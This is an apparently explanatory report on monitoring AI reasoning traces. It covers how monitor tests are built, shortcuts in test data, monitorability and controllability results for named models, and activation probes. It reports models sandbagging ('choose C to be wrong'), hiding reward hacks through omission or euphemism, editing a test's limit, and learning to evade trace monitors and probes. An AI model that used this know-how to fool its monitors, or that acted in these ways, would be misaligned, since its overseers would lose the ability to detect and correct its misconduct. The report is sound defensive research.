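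A threshold that works in a test doesn't always work in ordinary use. Mishra and colleagues set one version of CRA-Net to catch 90% of the harmful conversations in their artificial data, which put the threshold at 0.476. At that setting, its false-alarm rate on a sample of ordinary chats was 100%. When they used 1,000 of those chats to choose the threshold instead, the threshold rose to 0.492 and the false-alarm rate on those chats fell to zero. The paper lists a higher detection rate at the higher threshold (100% compared with 90%), which is impossible for one model on one set of texts, so the 90% is probably a target rather than a measurement.

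The harmless twins test whether the monitor interprets a reference correctly, but ordinary traffic is still needed to measure how often it will interrupt people needlessly. This takes a lot of text when the rate is low. If a monitor raises no alarms on 200 harmless texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

### When length gives the answer away

A monitor can score high on a badly built test while ignoring the meaning of the text. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme example in a public collection of 1,800 chats derived from CoSafe. All 750 harmful conversations had three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations had one, so counting user turns separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

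The comparison conversations weren't harmless either, since many were direct attacks in a single message. On this collection, a simple weighted sum of Mishra and colleagues' three signals scored 0.9999, while GPT-4o-mini, which read the full text, scored 0.659. On the team's own artificial conversations, which were all the same length, the weighted sum scored about 0.60 and GPT-4o-mini got a perfect score, so a builder who chose a monitor using the flawed collection would have picked the worse one.

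When Mishra and colleagues compared the same 750 harmful conversations with 132 ordinary three-turn chats, the weighted sum's score fell to 0.083, far below chance. It ranked the ordinary chats as more dangerous because they changed topic more, and the drift signal treats topic changes as a risk. Analysing each conversation length separately in the original collection wouldn't have helped, since every length contained only one kind of conversation.

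The first remedy is to score the test by length alone before running any monitor. The result should be close to 0.5. If it isn't, the builder has to give the harmful and harmless texts the same number of turns, and preferably the same number of words. The same check works for other crude features, such as the number of pronouns, the presence of a particular name or the position of the last instruction. A program that counts words can't identify who "her" refers to, so if it beats chance on the pronoun versions, the texts contain a shortcut. It can't beat chance on the gardener and auditor twins, because both texts have the same words and the same length.

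### A bias that two judges missed

Some shortcuts are harder to notice because each item looks fine on its own. In the first version of Xu's customer-data test, each of the 40 fields had one hand-written pair of values, the customer's own and one from another customer's record. The test depended on the values giving no clue to which was which. Xu had two leading language models check for clues, and both approved all 40 fields.

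Of the pairs, 28 had values that could be put in order, such as amounts or dates. In 25 of them, the other customer's value was the larger, the later or the higher in rank. If a coin had decided the order in each pair, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be:

2 × (1 + 28 + 378 + 3,276)/2²⁸ ≈ 0.000027

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which none, one, two or three of the 28 pairs can go against the rest, and the factor of 2 allows for a bias in either direction. This is the same sign test as the one for the 40 pairs with different verdicts. A monitor could beat chance by treating large values as leaks, without checking which field the customer had asked about.

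Repairing the test overturned three of Xu's results. One model had stayed at 50% however Xu set up the task, but it reached 79% on the repaired version. Reasoning had appeared to make monitors worse, but on the repaired test it made them better. Models given the customer's true stored value had averaged 90%, but their average fell to 68.2% because they had been relying partly on the size of the values instead of comparing them.

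Xu fixed this by drawing both values at random from the same pool and flipping a coin to decide which belonged to the customer, so the author's habits can't introduce the bias. This is safer than writing pairs by hand and testing them afterwards, because a sign test on 28 pairs detects only large biases. At the usual 5% level, at least 20 pairs have to lean the same way for the test to detect a bias.

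Someone writing estate cases by hand could easily introduce the wrong recipient second every time, or give the breaches slightly duller filler. A program should choose the names, the order of the introductions and the filler at random, then check the finished texts for accidents. In Xu's longer artificial sessions, such a check caught two filler passages that happened to contain values from the pools. Language models can help find confusing sentences, but their approval isn't evidence that a test is free of bias.

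### What a report on a monitor should contain

A test with none of these flaws can still be too easy. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's miss rate rose from under 1% to as much as 23% under harder tests. A report that gives a single detection rate therefore leaves out how the rate changes with the difficulty of the cases, which is what the reader most needs to know.

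| The report should give | So that a reader can tell |
|---|---|
| The monitor's model, prompt, window and threshold | whether the results apply to the monitor in use |
| Paired counts and intervals for each form and distance | which references it misses, and how precisely the test measured the loss |
| False-alarm rates on the twins and on ordinary traffic | whether it catches more only because it flags more |
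| Who wrote the texts, and how many the readers rejected | whether a miss was really a miss |
| Results for length and other crude features | whether the test contains a shortcut |
| The number of unreadable and "cannot tell" verdicts | whether the builder counted them as catches |

A reader also needs to know what happens after the monitor flags something. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined how AI companies review the finished work of agents they use internally. GovAI found published information from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders couldn't judge how well either system works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial harmful transcripts, but a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every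 transcript that employees flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of output they monitor, the share of artificial attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the delay before detection. The losses multiply. Suppose a company monitors 80% of its agents' output, its monitor flags 75% of the indirect breaches, its filters keep 90% of the flagged ones and its reviewers escalate 70% of what they see. The share of breaches that anyone acts on is:

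0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38

Indirect wording can lower the last two figures as well as the second, because a filter or a busy reviewer may dismiss "Send her the totals" when it appears without context. The builder should therefore run the pronoun versions through the whole process, including human review.

GovAI's last recommendation is to make artificial attacks resemble real ones, and Griffin and colleagues consider it an open problem to show convincingly that they do. For indirect reference, a builder can at least count how often each form occurs in the monitored model's traces and weight the test results by those frequencies. If 60% of the instructions covered by a rule are direct, 30% use pronouns and 10% use private names, and the monitor catches 90%, 75% and 40% of breaches in those forms, the weighted detection rate is 80.5%. That figure is reliable only if breaches use the same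 mix of forms as ordinary work.

The builder of a monitor makes many of these choices and has an interest in the result. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect a rogue agent and can be trusted. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and be open about their methods, results and access. For a test of indirect wording, that access should include the rejected texts and the monitor's individual verdicts, since a reader can't recover the paired counts from two percentages.

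AISI reports candidly on a monitor that looks for models cheating in AISI's tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated the miss rate using cases that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI presents its counts as lower bounds. The estimated miss rate could be too low if people mostly found plainly worded cases.

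## Finding out how plainly a model reasons, and keeping it plain

Matched pairs show how a monitor handles indirect wording that a builder wrote to test it. How often such wording appears in use depends on the model being monitored. Some models spell out each step, while others write a few clipped lines or nothing at all, and training can make a model write out more or less of its reasoning.

### Three kinds of test

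OpenAI's standard tests of monitorability come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. To mark the monitor's answers, the researchers have to know the correct ones, which are hard to establish when the question is why a model behaved as it did. They therefore built three kinds of test in which the set-up determines the correct answer.

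In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In one test, the model answers cybersecurity questions, and some prompts add that nobody will deploy the model if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. If the model gets more questions wrong with that addition, the addition is the cause, and the monitor should find signs of its influence in the trace, such as the line "So choose C to be wrong. Do it," which appeared in one trace.

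A process test uses problems that can be solved correctly in only a few ways. If a maths problem requires the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about remainders in division, a model that solves it must have used the theorem, and the monitor has to find where in the reasoning it did so. Guan and colleagues print two traces from such a problem, one that names the theorem and one that seems to apply it without saying so, in rather confusing prose. The second trace is about the closest of their examples to indirect reference.

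In an outcome-property test, misbehavior can be detected from the output alone. For example, if a programming task includes checks that a model can pass only by cheating, and the model's program passes them, the monitor should find evidence that the model decided to cheat.

Guan and colleagues score the monitor as Yan and colleagues did, multiplying the share of harmful cases it detects by the share of harmless cases it passes. Rates of 90% and 80% give a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. "Harmful" here means having the property in question, which may be as innocent as using a theorem.

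The product of the share of cheats caught and the share of honest work passed has an advantage over F1 for comparing models, because models cheat at different rates and F1 changes with that rate. If a monitor catches 99% of cheats and passes 99% of honest work, its F1 is 0.99 when half of a model's outputs are cheats but about 0.66 when 1% are. The product is 0.98 in both cases.

A low score doesn't show whether the problem is in the model or the monitor. Guan and colleagues point out that a monitor that can't read French can't monitor an honest trace written in French.

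With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, most frontier models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and further reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produces reasoning models, didn't materially lower the scores. In preliminary results, asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the resulting trace raised scores in many of the tests. In the estate example, the obvious follow-up question is who "her" refers to.

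OpenAI later released part of the test suite for others to use and added results to the published safety reports of several earlier models.

### Weaknesses in the released tests

Outside researchers who ran the released tests in August 2026 found that some of the truths built into them are shakier than they look.

Intervention tests have trouble with small effects. If a model answers B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% with one, at least half of its B answers in the hinted runs are due to the hint, but nobody can tell which. The test therefore gives a full detection score to a monitor that flags the hint's influence in at least half of those answers. If the hint had raised the rate only from 30% to 31%, flagging one in every 31 would be enough for a full score, so the test has to discard questions on which the hint has little effect. For three small open models, this left between 16%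 and 24% of the questions in two well-known sets and 3% to 5% in a third. Each model also keeps a different selection, so models given the same test are scored on different questions.

Process tests are a poor way to measure false alarms, because a model that gets the answer wrong may still have tried the method the monitor is looking for. A model that uses a valid method nobody listed will also look unmonitorable, however clearly it explains itself.

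Some of the programming tasks meant to be impossible can be solved. Their length limits are set by reducing the length of a reference solution, which is often longer than necessary. One reference solution had 1,317 characters, which led to a limit of 96, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program in 93. The test would count that honest program as cheating and penalise the monitor for finding nothing wrong. Another limit, of 20 characters, was so low that the model took it for a typing error, changed it in the test file and explained why. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is cheating.

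Such cases matter because so few attempts pass. On the tasks with length limits, DeepSeek's programs passed every check in 24 of 250 attempts. If six of those 24 programs were honest, a perfect monitor would appear to catch only 75% of the cheats.

The same researchers objected that only outcome-property tests measure how well a monitor detects harmful acts, since the others measure how well a model explains its answers. This is a fair objection to using the combined score as a measure of safety. It applies less to indirect wording, because whether a model names the theorem it is using is close to what the builder wants to know.

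### Whether a model can hide reasoning it needs

In early 2026, there was good reason to think models couldn't shape their traces much. Korbak and colleagues' working-memory argument implies that a model has to write out long reasoning, and in March OpenAI found that models were bad at altering what they wrote. It gave 13 reasoning models ordinary questions with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. OpenAI measures controllability as the share of traces that comply, which ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it.

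Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning made control harder. One small open model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

The instruction to avoid certain words is the part of the test most relevant to indirect reference. An assistant told not to write "totals" can comply by leaving the totals out of its reasoning or by calling them "the figures", and the test counts both as success. A low controllability score therefore suggests that a model is bad at both omission and deliberate renaming, but a high score doesn't show which one it is good at. The score also doesn't measure a model's use of pronouns for brevity, which takes no special control.

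OpenAI's range probably missed at least one model. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning trace than any current model, and nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests, six months after the reassuring result. The card includes results from OpenAI and AISI.

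| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction about the trace, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed the instruction about the trace (AISI) | not reported | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in maths without written reasoning (AISI) | not reported | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

A model's time horizon is roughly how long people need to solve problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's is nearly nine times as long as Sol's, although AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. AISI also had little time for testing and did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

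The two abilities can combine. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else, Astra filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. The trace omitted the question entirely, but recalling a fact takes little reasoning. AISI found that Astra's control over its trace, like that of earlier models, weakens considerably over longer stretches.

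OpenAI also tested hidden tasks that do need reasoning by having Astra covertly solve difficult maths problems during programming work. It chose problems that Astra needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that read the full record and looked for irrelevant maths always caught it. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be largely limited to misconduct that requires no written reasoning.

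A commentary on the system card, *astra is hard to monitor*, disputes that last step, because a task may require written reasoning without requiring the writer to record anything incriminating. For example, someone plotting a revolution while watched by the secret police can still usefully write train schedules in a notebook, as long as they don't mention the revolution.

The objection applies strongly to indirect reference. An estate assistant that adds up 200 receipts may have to write out the sums as working memory, where a monitor will see them. But deciding to give the result to Rosa takes one short step, which the assistant can leave out or write as "she'll want these". In the maths test, the monitor was also told what to look for, and maths is easier to notice in a programming trace than a pronoun is.

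Models also seem likely to become able to do more without writing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that this ability improves with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity in the base model, the model before it learns to reason. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers work hard to lower it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence for the link and asks every frontier developer to publish its own figures. AISI had warned in May that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without intervention, and the weakening that Taylor and colleagues reported in December fits that forecast.

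The rise in controllability has no settled explanation. The March result suggested that reinforcement learning reduces it, but the November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it. It rose during Astra's training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise Astra's traces to any significant degree, and quite confident that the architecture isn't the cause. *astra is hard to monitor* argues that the fall in monitorability is too large to come from greater ability alone, and lists training data that now discusses how companies monitor traces among the suspected causes. Until someone finds the cause, a low score for one model is poor evidence about the next model's score.

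### Omission and euphemism in GPT-6 Astra's traces

OpenAI also ran Guan and colleagues' tests on Astra, this time with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Monitors that read only the trace scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI then investigated why, test by test, so this is some of the best available evidence on how much indirect wording matters in a recent model's traces.

| Where the monitor had trouble | What it had to work with | Kind of problem |
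|---|---|---|
| Most of the tests | Short traces, more of them empty or nearly empty | Omission |
| Health questions that include a patient's opinion | A separate reason for the answer, with no mention of the opinion's influence | Omission |
| Impossible programming tasks | A workaround described as ordinary reorganisation of the code | Euphemism |
| Tasks that require the user's consent | In some cases, consent given in a later message that the monitor couldn't see | Missing context |

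Most of the overall gap came from omission. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long traces of similar length, which suggests that Astra still explains itself reasonably well when it writes enough. Longer traces didn't help on the health questions. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in each trace Astra gave a separate, respectable reason. In one test, Astra also wrote less when OpenAI merely mentioned a trace monitor.

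The programming tasks show indirect wording most clearly. Astra often described a workaround as normal division of code into modules, while Sol tended to describe the same workaround as bypassing a limit. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic. It attributes most of the gap at short lengths to the monitor's threshold and doesn't take the wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but considers it consistent with more motivated reasoning, in which a model builds a justification for an action it already favors.

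Good programmers divide code into modules every day, so a monitor has to check whether the change gets round the limit.

AISI found Astra's traces generally understandable but more compressed than those of Sol or GPT-5.5, with more unclear phrases. It expects that context would explain some of these phrases but not all. Those that context would explain are references that a monitor could resolve if it saw more of the text. The rest may be private shorthand or the vocabulary drift that Schulz describes. AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra writes less legibly in the later turns of a long task, when a monitor is most likely to have lost the earlier text.

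On this evidence, omission is the main cause of Astra's lower scores, and indirect wording is a minor one. But the tests weren't designed to count pronouns or private names, so the proportion could differ in other work.

A builder can roughly estimate how often a particular model's indirect wording causes a monitor to miss misconduct. The builder mixes the traces the monitor missed with some harmless ones and gives them to a person who doesn't know which are which, because someone who already knows the answer will tend to read it into the text. That person rewrites each trace, replacing every indirect reference with what it refers to and adding nothing else. If the monitor catches the rewritten trace, the original wording was the problem. If the rewritten trace contains no evidence of the misconduct, the model left it out. If the evidence is plain and the monitor still passes the trace, the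 monitor needs to be improved.

### How training changes what a model writes

A developer can damage a reasoning trace most directly by punishing the model for what it writes there. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues found that penalising bad thoughts can remove the signs of misbehaviour from the trace without stopping the misbehaviour. The penalty depends on what the model writes, so the easiest way to avoid it is to leave those thoughts out of the trace.

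Google has since seen something similar in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng quotes the figures from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. While the grader could see the model's thoughts, features of its solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, and hacking-related words became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

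These figures also contain a hint about wording. If the number of hacks rose by 26% and the share that the trace disclosed fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, the number of disclosed hacks changed by a factor of:

1.26 × 63.6 / 88.8 ≈ 0.90

So the model still disclosed about 90% as many hacks as before, but hacking-related words fell to 39% of their former frequency. Omission can't explain the whole drop, so the traces that still admitted a hack must have used such words less than half as often, as one would expect if the model had moved to milder or less direct language. The calculation is rough because it treats those features as a count of hacks, and longer traces would also make the words less frequent. Still, it suggests that a monitor that relies on words about cheating would lose more than the 36.4% figure implies.

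Penalties do not always do visible damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces while training some models, investigated, and concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

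Whether a reward for the trace does harm may depend on how it fits with the reward for the answer. A 2026 post, *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*, proposes a way to sort pairs of rewards by this fit. If the text that earns the trace reward also helps the model reach a good answer, training reinforces useful reasoning. Training does harm when the two rewards conflict, for example when the answer depends on tracking coin flips but the trace reward discourages any mention of coins. The results of training experiments on coin-flip tracking and on a programming task matched these predictions.

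Developers can also make traces less informative without judging their content. Many reward short reasoning because it costs less, and a model that learns to be brief may drop the clause that explained who "her" was. Models also learn from text that describes how people monitor AI systems. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents of this kind can make its traces harder to monitor, even though the training doesn't reward or punish any trace.

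### Leaving the trace alone

The first remedy is for developers not to use the monitor's flags as a training signal. The monitor then remains useful for measurement, because the model hasn't been trained to satisfy it. OpenAI has committed not to apply such training pressure directly to the reasoning traces of its frontier models. This restraint isn't enough, though, since Astra's monitorability fell even though OpenAI believes it largely kept to the rule.

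Developers can also hide the reasoning from any grader that judges how good the output looks. A grader that rewards tact, brevity or a reassuring tone will also reward those qualities in the reasoning if it can read it. Google's run provides some evidence that hiding the reasoning works. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning.

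Separation has a limit, because the same model writes both texts. An estate assistant that has learned to write "we had to let him go" in letters to staff may begin to think in those terms too. A developer can check for this by counting how often euphemisms and unexplained names appear in traces from successive stages of training. The count isn't used as a reward, so it puts no pressure on the model.

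### Rewarding informative traces

The remaining approach is to reward a trace for being informative, without using a monitor from which the model could learn what looks suspicious. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, does this using the mutual information between the trace and the output that follows it, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

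For one prompt x, the model writes several traces z₁ to zₙ, each with its own output. The reward for trace i compares how likely its output oᵢ is after that trace with how likely it is on average after all the traces:

reward = [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n traces)] / length of oᵢ

Suppose the assistant writes four traces about the week's paperwork, and the first leads to an email sending Dana the totals. The model gives that email a probability of 0.9 after the first trace and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.4, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.81. If all four traces discussed only the weather, the email would be equally likely after each, and the reward would be zero.

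Anwar, Bakker and colleagues add two refinements. They cap the rewards of the most informative quarter of the traces, so that the model gains more from improving its worst ones. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace. Otherwise it could raise its reward by inventing a code, for instance by using a remark about rain to mean that Rosa gets the totals.

They tried the method on three models whose traces had become less informative because of earlier training. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to reason briefly. A language model gave each trace a single score from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility. The training for brevity had lowered the average score on a set of difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On two other sets of questions, which the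 model hadn't trained on, it recovered 42% and 24%. The paper's abstract says the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates the results on those two sets.

The second was a small Qwen model that had learned to pass the visible checks on programming tasks while hiding its cheating from a trace monitor.

| Training | Cheats caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Guan and colleagues' score |
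|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, the model still hides its cheating | 1.4% | 2.9% | 49% | 0.01 |
| Reward for informative traces | 54.5% | 20.1% | 67% | 0.44 |
| The same, with the penalty for changed meanings | 37.4% | 3.9% | 67% | 0.36 |

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prefer the version with the penalty. Its balanced accuracy is no better and its product score is lower, but it raises far fewer false alarms, and its programs were honest and correct more often (48.6% of the time). False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. If 1% of outputs were cheats, about one flag in 11 would be right with the penalty, versus one in 38 without it. The monitor would still miss more than 60% of the cheats.

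Longer traces alone did not explain the result. Rewarding the model for length instead made its traces grow just as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheats.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports an improvement in the third model too, which training on synthetic documents had made less monitorable. The method also helped monitors and probes of internal activations predict unsafe answers from models that had not first been made less monitorable. In the tests on GPT-OSS, controllability did not rise meaningfully once trace length was taken into account, so the training doesn't seem to teach a model to control how its reasoning looks.

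The reward addresses omission but does little to reduce indirect wording, because its formula uses probabilities calculated by the same model that wrote the trace. If the model can resolve "her" to Rosa, "Send her the totals" predicts the email just as well as "Send Rosa the totals" and earns the same reward. The penalty discourages giving a trace a new meaning, but it doesn't discourage a pronoun or private name that the model can already resolve.

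A developer could have a different model calculate the probabilities from a limited window, so that a reference would earn the reward only if that second model could resolve it. That would favour names over pronouns. It would also bring back some of the danger of training against a monitor, because the model being trained would learn what a particular reader does and doesn't understand. None of these experiments tested this approach.

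### When someone else trained the model

Most people who build monitors can't retrain the model they monitor, but they can often choose how much it reasons. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can often match or nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and be much easier to monitor. They call the extra computing this takes, and the small loss of ability it sometimes brings, a monitorability tax. The tradeoff may be especially worthwhile for Astra, since its traces at medium effort are far shorter than Sol's and several of its problems shrink when it reasons longer.

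They can also ask the developer for figures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies publish four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the trace adds to detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none covers all four. For indirect wording, naturalness is the indicator to ask about first, and the figure should be for the exact version in use, because controllability changed so much between Sol and Astra.

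A builder should also find out which text the monitor will receive. Outside users often get only a summary of the trace, and sometimes not even that. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

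## Adding evidence that does not depend on wording

When a trace mentions both Rosa and Dana before "Send her the totals", even a careful reader can't tell who "her" is. The model's internal activations, its actions, its final answer, or its reply to a direct question can sometimes settle it. Each takes extra work to use, and usually only someone who runs the model can read its activations.

### How a probe works

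Activations are the numbers a model computes internally for each token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a builder runs the model on labelled texts, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until the probe's probabilities fit the labels.

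A simpler method uses only averages. Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, had a language model mark which of 20 behaviours, such as stating a legal concern, each of about 52,000 sentences from reasoning traces showed. For each behaviour, they took the average activations of the sentences that showed it and subtracted the average of those that didn't. The difference is a direction, and the more closely a new sentence's activations align with it, the more likely the sentence is to show the behaviour. The directions separated the sentences best in the models' middle layers.

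A probe is useful for indirect reference because it can draw on more context than the text monitor has. By the time the assistant writes "her", it has processed everything in its context, including files the text monitor never receives. The activations at that word can therefore reflect a passage many pages earlier that introduced the person.

### Whether the meaning is there to find

If the assistant writes "her" and later addresses an email to Rosa, it must have connected the two at some point. But it may have done so only when it reached the address line, so a builder can't assume that the activations at "her" already represent Rosa.

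Some experiments suggest that probes can detect a meaning even when the wording changes. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) tested probes for particular people and US states on a model that reasoned in encoded text. It improved each probe by subtracting the model's activations for random words. The probe's signal peaked where the encoded text discussed the right person or state, most clearly around layer 20. A builder might make a probe for Rosa in a similar way, but a pronoun hides a name differently than a code does, and this experiment didn't test pronouns.

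Probes are less promising for vague words. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) compared ambiguous invented words with general ones. Adding a word that settled an ambiguity changed the activations, especially in the middle layers, but adding a more specific word to a general one had no such clear effect. The specific and general words may have been too similar for the method to separate, or the model may leave a general word unspecified until the detail matters. If the assistant writes "Someone on the staff can have the totals", there may be no particular person for a probe to find.

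A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used five models, each fine-tuned to keep a different word secret. Linear probes could tell the models apart even when the models processed identical text or wrote about something else. Yet in some conditions, the model's output layer didn't rank the secret word highly. The probes had found a reliable signature of each model, but that doesn't show they could detect a reference to the secret word in a given sentence.

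*They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a study of whether models represent what a speaker intends, used controls that would help here. It matched its texts in surface wording, tested its probes on a phrasing left out of their training, and compared them with a classifier given only which words occurred. For the estate, a builder could train a probe on traces that end in "Send her the totals", where the only woman introduced is Rosa in half the traces and Dana in the other half. The probe should then recognise Rosa in traces that say "the woman who does the roses". If it can't, it has probably learned something about the training sentences instead of who the words refer to.

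### The probe in Anthropic's safeguards

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues added to Anthropic's cascade has the best evidence from real use, although it monitors chats rather than reasoning traces. They had only one training label for each whole exchange, harmful or not, but the probe had to score every token, so they changed the usual training method in two ways.

They first smoothed the scores by averaging over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't cause an alarm. When the probe is in use, a running average that favours recent tokens replaces the fixed window. They then weighted the training loss, the error that training reduces, towards the points where the probe was most confident of harm. If z is the smoothed score before conversion to a probability, each point's weight is proportional to e^z.

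Suppose the estate trace that breaks the rule gets a score of −4 after "Rosa is the gardener", −4 after "Send her" and 2 after "the totals". The last point gets this share of the weight:

e² / (e² + 2e⁻⁴) ≈ 99.5%

Training therefore barely penalises the probe for treating "Rosa is the gardener" as harmless, although the whole exchange is labelled harmful. An unweighted loss would push the score for that opening towards 50% if it appeared equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges. The method does not require the builder to label the exact point where a breach becomes complete.

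The smoothing is less suited to indirect reference because it relies on harmful content producing a signal that lasts many tokens, and a pronoun usually takes up one. If only the activations at "her" reveal the reference to Rosa, averaging them with those at 15 other tokens could hide it.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, a lower rate than with the smaller of their two text classifiers and almost as low as with the larger. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The results also don't separate attacks that used indirect wording from the rest.

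Running the probe takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The larger burdens are getting access to the activations and having to fit and test a new probe for each new version of the model.

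In the finished system, when the probe sends an exchange on to the text classifier, the final score is:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the wording looks harmless and the classifier gives −2 (a probability of 12%), but the probe gives 3 (95%), the combined score is 0.75, or 68%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. On the recorded attacks, combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

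### Disguised reasoning and fine distinctions

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested probes directly on reasoning traces. It trained open models with one reward for doing the task and another for satisfying a trace monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while still cheating. One environment used basic programming problems that the models could have solved honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, cheating was the only way to earn the reward.

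In the study, linear probes on the reasoning kept "high recall" after the text monitor stopped working. Recall is the detection rate, which is of little use for judging a probe without a false-alarm rate. The result supports using probes to detect cheating that a trace conceals, but it doesn't show whether the traces omitted the cheating or described it indirectly.

Cheating versus honest work is also a broad distinction, and the probes that Kakkar and colleagues tested on *HarmThoughts* did much worse with 16 labels than with two. Linear probes were the best of the three activation methods they compared. With 16 labels, these probes ranked the right label first for 62% to 67% of sentences and in the top five for about 97%. The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds because some labels are much more common than others.

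The estate needs a probe that makes an even finer distinction. A probe for harm won't help if it was trained on questions about weapons, because sending a gardener some totals is harmful only under the estate's rule. A probe for who "her" refers to would be more useful, but nobody has shown that one works reliably on reasoning traces. Chacón Menke and colleagues leave to future work the related question of whether directions learned from behaviour that appears in the text can detect the same behaviour when it doesn't.

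Developers also have to keep probes out of training. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that a model trained against a deception probe can learn to evade it. Deliberate attacks can defeat some probes too, according to *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*.

### What an action record can settle

The estate's mail system needs an address to deliver a message, so the assistant can't send the totals without making a tool call, a structured request to another program, that includes one. If the trace contains "Send her the totals" and the call contains rosa@estate.example, the monitor can identify the recipient from the address without resolving the pronoun.

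The monitor still needs the staff list to know that Rosa is the gardener. Other actions leave more to find out.

| What the assistant does | What the record shows | What the monitor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Emails totals.csv to Rosa | The recipient and the file's name | Rosa's job |
| Emails seedlings.csv to Rosa | The recipient and a misleading name | The file's contents |
| Emails the totals to office@estate.example | A shared address | A list of who reads that mailbox |
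| Writes a program that will email the totals on Friday | A new program | What the program will do when it runs |
| Asks a colleague to leave the blue folder on the bench | A message to the colleague | What the folder contains and who will collect it |

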